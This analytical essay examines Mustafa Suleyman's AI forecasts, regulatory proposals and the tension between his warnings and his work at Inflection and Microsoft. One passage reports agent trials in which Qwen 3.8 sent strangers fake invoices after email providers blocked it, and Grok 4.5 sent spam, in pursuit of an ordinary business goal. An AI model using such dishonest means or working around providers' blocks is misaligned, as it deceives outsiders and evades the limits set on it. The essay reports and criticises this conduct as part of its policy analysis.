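Suleyman also told 80,000 Hours he was "pretty confident" that open-weight models would stay two to three years behind the best closed models for at least five years. He expected older abilities to become much cheaper to use in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and three years later developers got similar results from models with 1.5 or 2 billion, which far more people could afford to run.

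His plan depends heavily on that lag. With two or three years, a government could watch how people used a dangerous closed model and pass a law before anyone could download an equally capable one. A much shorter lag would strengthen his warning about the spread of powerful tools, but would leave governments little time to act.

Suleyman underestimated how soon AI would act on its own. In 2023 he expected danger from misuse within the next few years, but stood by "a decade timeframe", loosely meaning the medium term, before a model could cause mass harm on its own. Dataconomy reports that after he moved to Microsoft, he still thought AI systems might become autonomous, set their own goals and improve their own code in five to ten years. By late 2026 the agents in Andon Labs' trial were choosing their own business ideas and running the businesses largely by themselves, although people had set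 the goal.

The fake invoices and the spam also fit badly with his division between misuse and autonomy. According to Bottleneck Labs, Qwen 3.8 started sending strangers fake invoices after email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. Grok 4.5 sent the spam, which was bad enough that one user complained publicly.

This doesn't refute the ten-year forecast, since it fell far short of mass harm and the forecast runs to 2033. But no bad actor was involved. The researchers had given the models an ordinary goal, and the models used dishonest means to reach it. Containment designed to detect only criminals and self-improving machines would miss this.

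### White-collar work

In February 2026 Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. Michael Davis, a law researcher, wrote a rebuttal that May for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). He thought the tasks Suleyman had in mind were mostly routine computer work, such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. Suleyman had suggested that AI would take over much of medical diagnosis and leave doctors to care for patients, and Davis replied that caring for patients was already their most fundamental task. He accused the industry of exploiting vague words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy".

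The deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Davis is right that doing most of a profession's tasks is different from replacing the profession. A lawyer whose software drafts every contract still has to win clients and answer for mistakes. Suleyman seems to have moved towards this view, judging by the headline of a later Decoder interview, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. But Davis's doubt that these systems deserve to be called intelligent does little to show that they can't do the work. The business trials are better evidence for caution, because the agents could do many of the separate tasks but still couldn't run the business at a profit.

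### The "silicon species"

Suleyman's tone about AI itself had changed a good deal by then. In December 2025 he promised in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He went further in a BBC interview in September 2026, saying that companies that build systems with their own objectives, money and assets are "essentially seeding a new silicon ..." (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*). He said this species would compete with people for resources however much it loved them.

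A species that competes for resources sounds much like the escaping model that Suleyman dismissed as anthropomorphism in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that he was "not in the AGI intelligence explosion camp". But he still objects to anthropomorphism. In an essay that week, he criticised Anthropic for training Claude to have human-like qualities and insisted that AI systems are not conscious and have no innate preferences.

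The two positions are compatible, because a system without feelings can still compete for resources if it has a goal and the means to pursue it. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) makes clear that his warning depends on people supplying both. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, welcomed this as the sort of conversation countries should be having, and contrasted it with the "histrionics" of some AI companies. Hunt noted that Suleyman hadn't said exactly which controls he wanted, or whether they should be compulsory.

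The warning is also in tension with the Modern Turing Test, which an AI passes by turning money into more money. In 2023 Suleyman assumed that a human would manage the bank account at first, but in Andon Labs' trial each AI-run business had its own account.

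## The warning and the business: Inflection in 2023, Microsoft from 2024

Suleyman has issued his warnings while running companies that build AI. Some critics call this hypocrisy, because he is speeding up what he says should slow down. Others suspect that the rules he proposes are self-serving, since licences and limits on open models would protect well-funded firms from cheaper rivals. Still others say his warnings serve as advertising, because a technology powerful enough to bring down governments sounds like a good investment. These charges need separate answers, since whether he is sincere doesn't settle whether his rules are good or whether he would profit from them.

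Shapiro aimed the charge of hypocrisy at the book itself, though only in brackets. After noting that Suleyman doesn't support a moratorium, he added, "he did just start a new AI company". Kirkus Reviews also remarked that he might seem a strange person to write about the dangers of AI, but decided that his expertise was a reason to listen. Listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast put the charge most fully, in questions about whether his company was speeding up the race. (Suleyman gets it from the other side too. He told Wiblin that people in Silicon Valley sometimes call him a "decel", or decelerationist.)

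The other two charges come mostly from people talking about AI executives in general. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction to get laws that would hurt open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they were supposed to restrain. Neither man was reviewing *The Coming Wave*, and LeCun did not name Suleyman. In the review *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, Giansiracusa opens with the technology industry's habit of overselling its next big thing, but then disputes Suleyman's forecasts rather than his motives.

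### What Inflection was building

On 29 June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia. That brought its total to $1.525 billion, or about $38 million for each of its 40 or so employees. It was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's best chips at the time. Suleyman said this was about three times the power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. In September he told 80,000 Hours that 6,000 of the chips were running and that all 22,000 would be by December. (He also said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, which wouldn't have got it there.)

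Some of the book's best-known admirers had invested in the company. Schmidt launched the book in New York, and Hoffman and Gates both recommended it. Their praise may well be sincere, but readers should know about the investments.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Wiblin pointed out that the book calls for "buying time, slowing down", while Inflection might soon train a language model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4. He asked whether Suleyman wasn't helping to speed up the race.

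Suleyman replied that the main threat was the proliferation of power, and that a training run of that size was not dangerous in itself. His reply has some merit, since a model that stays on Inflection's computers gives nobody else its weights, and Pi didn't write computer code. But expensive models lead to cheaper ones, as Suleyman's own example of GPT-3 showed. If a frontier model's abilities reach almost everyone within a few years, training it contributes to proliferation. He considered the misuse of centralised power equally bad, and a company with one of the world's largest clusters adds to that danger however carefully it guards its weights.

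He then argued that the commercial, scientific and geopolitical incentives were overwhelming, so "me not participating" wouldn't make the models any less likely to be built. Any competitor can make the same argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google by then owned DeepMind, Suleyman's first company, and Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, writes that Google's purchase of DeepMind in many ways started today's race. So DeepMind had helped to provoke the founding of one of the rivals that Suleyman could later cite as a reason to carry on.

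Suleyman's argument also addresses whether the models would exist at all, when Wiblin had asked about speed. Ten companies could each be right that the models would be built without them, yet together bring the models forward by years, which matters because Suleyman wants to buy time.

For Inflection alone, though, Suleyman was probably right. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the company in 2024, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* describes Pi as a weak competitor with a very small share of chatbot visits. Rivals could easily have copied many of the features Inflection was developing. The world would probably have much the same AI today if Inflection had never existed. That is harder to say of Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied much of its computing power.

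His argument works best as a case for a law that binds everyone. A person can think that stopping alone is pointless and still want everyone to stop, just as people can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Suleyman did ask for laws, but anyone who uses this argument to excuse himself ought to press hard for them, and by November 2025 his emphasis had changed. Asked about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation, he replied, "David's totally right, we should accelerate," and added that companies should go as fast as they could without causing harm (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*).

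Suleyman next argued that people who build AI get a say in how it is governed. Inflection was one of seven companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, on matters such as security testing and insider threats. He wanted the law to require some of them. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. So being involved may have given Suleyman some influence, but not for long. A person can also be heard without a company. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and he got a great deal of attention.

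Suleyman told Wiblin that he would step back from recursive self-improvement and autonomy when developers needed to: "then I will. And we should." He didn't say how anyone would recognise that moment, and he left the decision to himself.

### Rules that suit the people proposing them

When Suleyman called for government licensing in September 2023, others in the industry had already done so. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May, and Microsoft, one of Inflection's main investors, had published its own licensing proposal the same month. A company with $1.5 billion can easily afford the lawyers and auditors that a licence requires, while a university laboratory may not be able to. Open models would be even harder to license, so it is reasonable to suspect an AI executive who asks for such rules.

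The details of Suleyman's version make it look less self-serving. He told Axios that he saw no real harm at that stage, and that companies would welcome government involvement once their models were 100 times larger than the leading ones of the day. Such a high threshold would have exempted small developers but applied to Inflection, which expected to reach it within 18 months. Until then, Inflection could have trained whatever it liked. It never came close to the threshold, and by its own account, the model it released in March 2024 used only 40% of GPT-4's training compute.

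Suleyman had a more obvious interest in limiting open models, which competed with Inflection's, and he brought this up himself. He said he understood why open-source developers were angry, accepted that he seemed to be "reinforcing my own success", and called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He still believed he was right, and hoped that other people could make the argument too. Wiblin agreed with him, and noted that he didn't run an AI company himself.

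An argument can be sound even if the person making it has a motive to mislead. People with no money in AI can investigate whether anyone can recall a model after its release, and what a criminal could do with it. The motive matters more when readers have to take Suleyman's word for something. The best example is his assurance that Inflection's own training run would be safe, which suited the company and which outsiders had little way to check.

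Self-interest doesn't explain everything Suleyman said, though. He praised Llama 2, and he overestimated how hard it is to strip out safety training, which made open models seem safer than they were. If he had been trying to frighten people about his competitors, he would have wanted those models to seem more dangerous.

### Is alarm good advertising?

The charge that the warning was advertising doesn't fit the book well. Inflection had already announced $1.3 billion in funding two months before publication, and it was promising "a kind and supportive companion". Warning of a billion deaths from an engineered virus would be an odd way to advertise that product. Hoffman, who co-founded the company and invested in it, advised against dwelling on risk, so at least one experienced investor didn't think fear would help. Suleyman's worry is also much older than the product. He told VentureBeat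 that it went back nearly 15 years, to his time in London, when only a small group of academics took much interest. Albergotti considers the concern genuine because Suleyman was talking about it long before ChatGPT.

Alarm may impress investors and governments more than customers. Hype is a fairer complaint about what the industry has said since. Goldman and Kahn wrote in 2025 that superintelligence was, for the moment, "better marketing than science", referring to the label that Meta, Microsoft and others had given their research teams, not to Suleyman's book.

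Albergotti noticed a subtler overlap between the warning and the business. Microsoft sells mostly to companies, which want software that works reliably without constant supervision, so "AI under human control" describes both a safety policy and a good office product. Companies will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their accounts, which gives Microsoft a commercial reason to prevent ordinary failures of that kind. It has much less commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as an agent helping a stranger make a virus, because its customers gain very little from that protection.

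### From a chatbot to superintelligence

When Microsoft and Nvidia invested in 2023, Suleyman said that Inflection remained independent. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired him, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and several colleagues. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and obtained a non-exclusive licence to use its technology. Reuters reported a price of about $650 million, mostly for the licence. The CMA treated the deal as a merger, reasoning that a team's know-how can be the core of an AI business. It cleared the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

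The deal is also awkward for Suleyman's claim to Axios in 2023 that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of older technology companies. He mentioned that they had set up public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to consider the public as well as shareholders. Inflection was one of them, but its duty stayed with the company when nearly all its employees went to Microsoft.

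In September 2023 Suleyman counted Inflection's refusal to let other people build on its model as a safety measure. Inflection had begun to loosen this self-imposed limit by the time of the deal. The CMA found that it was then in the early stages of a business that would have supplied its models to companies.

In the same interview Suleyman said, "we're not an AGI company; we're not trying to build a superintelligence." In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. Four months later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, handed its Copilot assistant to another executive, Jacob Andreou, so that Suleyman could concentrate on superintelligence and the most advanced models. GeekWire described this as a narrowing of Suleyman's role, but he presented it to his staff as a step he had long wanted. He began his message, published with Nadella's in *Announcing Copilot leadership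 update*, by saying that he came to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence".

That is hard to reconcile with the job he took in 2024, running consumer products. At the time, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and limited the size of the models it could train. Perhaps he had the mission in mind from the start and was waiting for the agreement to change, or perhaps he later revised his account to make it more consistent.

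Suleyman's explanation for the new direction is partly commercial. He told Goldman and Kahn that the limit on model size had been "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale, and that Microsoft wanted to be self-sufficient. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up. But Suleyman also says that his "humanist" superintelligence is different from what he declined to build before. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he rejects a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

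On that account he has kept his distance from recursive self-improvement, at least of the runaway kind. It is less clear whether he has done the same with autonomy. Microsoft now sells agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and the site that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) also carries an advertisement for an "agentic" coding model from Suleyman's own unit. Nadella says that Microsoft's agents have "clear user control points", so they may not have the kind of autonomy that worried Suleyman in 2023. But Suleyman had reassured Wiblin partly by pointing out that Pi was deliberately not general and didn't write code, and he can't say either of those things about Microsoft's products.

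In December 2026 Suleyman said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the most advanced models. He gave the high cost of being at the frontier as the reason, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. Such a short delay wouldn't do much to slow the race, and a company that holds back to save money may stop doing so when costs fall.

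### Why outside oversight failed

The best evidence of Suleyman's sincerity is that he spent years trying to let outsiders supervise his work, and sought much more than he needed just to look responsible. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. A later nine-member board took two years to set up. As a "global interest company", DeepMind would have been limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that many charities use, and its charter would have let it spend large sums on scientific and social projects.

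Suleyman blames the collapse of the nine-member board on "cancel culture". Wiblin thought the problem was more basic, because sharing power with the public means sharing it with people whose opinions many Google employees find offensive, and a representative board is impossible if staff won't accept that. Suleyman agreed, and when Wiblin asked him for a realistic next step, he said, "I'm really stuck."

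But the board would also have been weak if everyone had liked its members, because it depended on what the company chose to show it, and the company could abandon it. If a week of bad publicity was enough to persuade Google that the board was a waste of time, the board would probably not have lasted long after telling Google to give up a profitable product. DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman led, had a panel of independent reviewers from 2016 and let them publish their findings. Google wound the panel up after deciding in 2018 to absorb the division, not because of a campaign against its members.

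This casts doubt on Suleyman's hope that companies can build a purpose beyond profit into the way they work. Companies tend to tolerate oversight only while it places little burden on them, so someone they can't dismiss has to impose it. That strengthens the case for government licensing, the proposal that critics of AI executives find most suspicious.

Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026, meant to keep its models under human control from 2027. Microsoft invited the public to comment, but it will decide which comments to accept, and because the code is voluntary, it can change the rules later.
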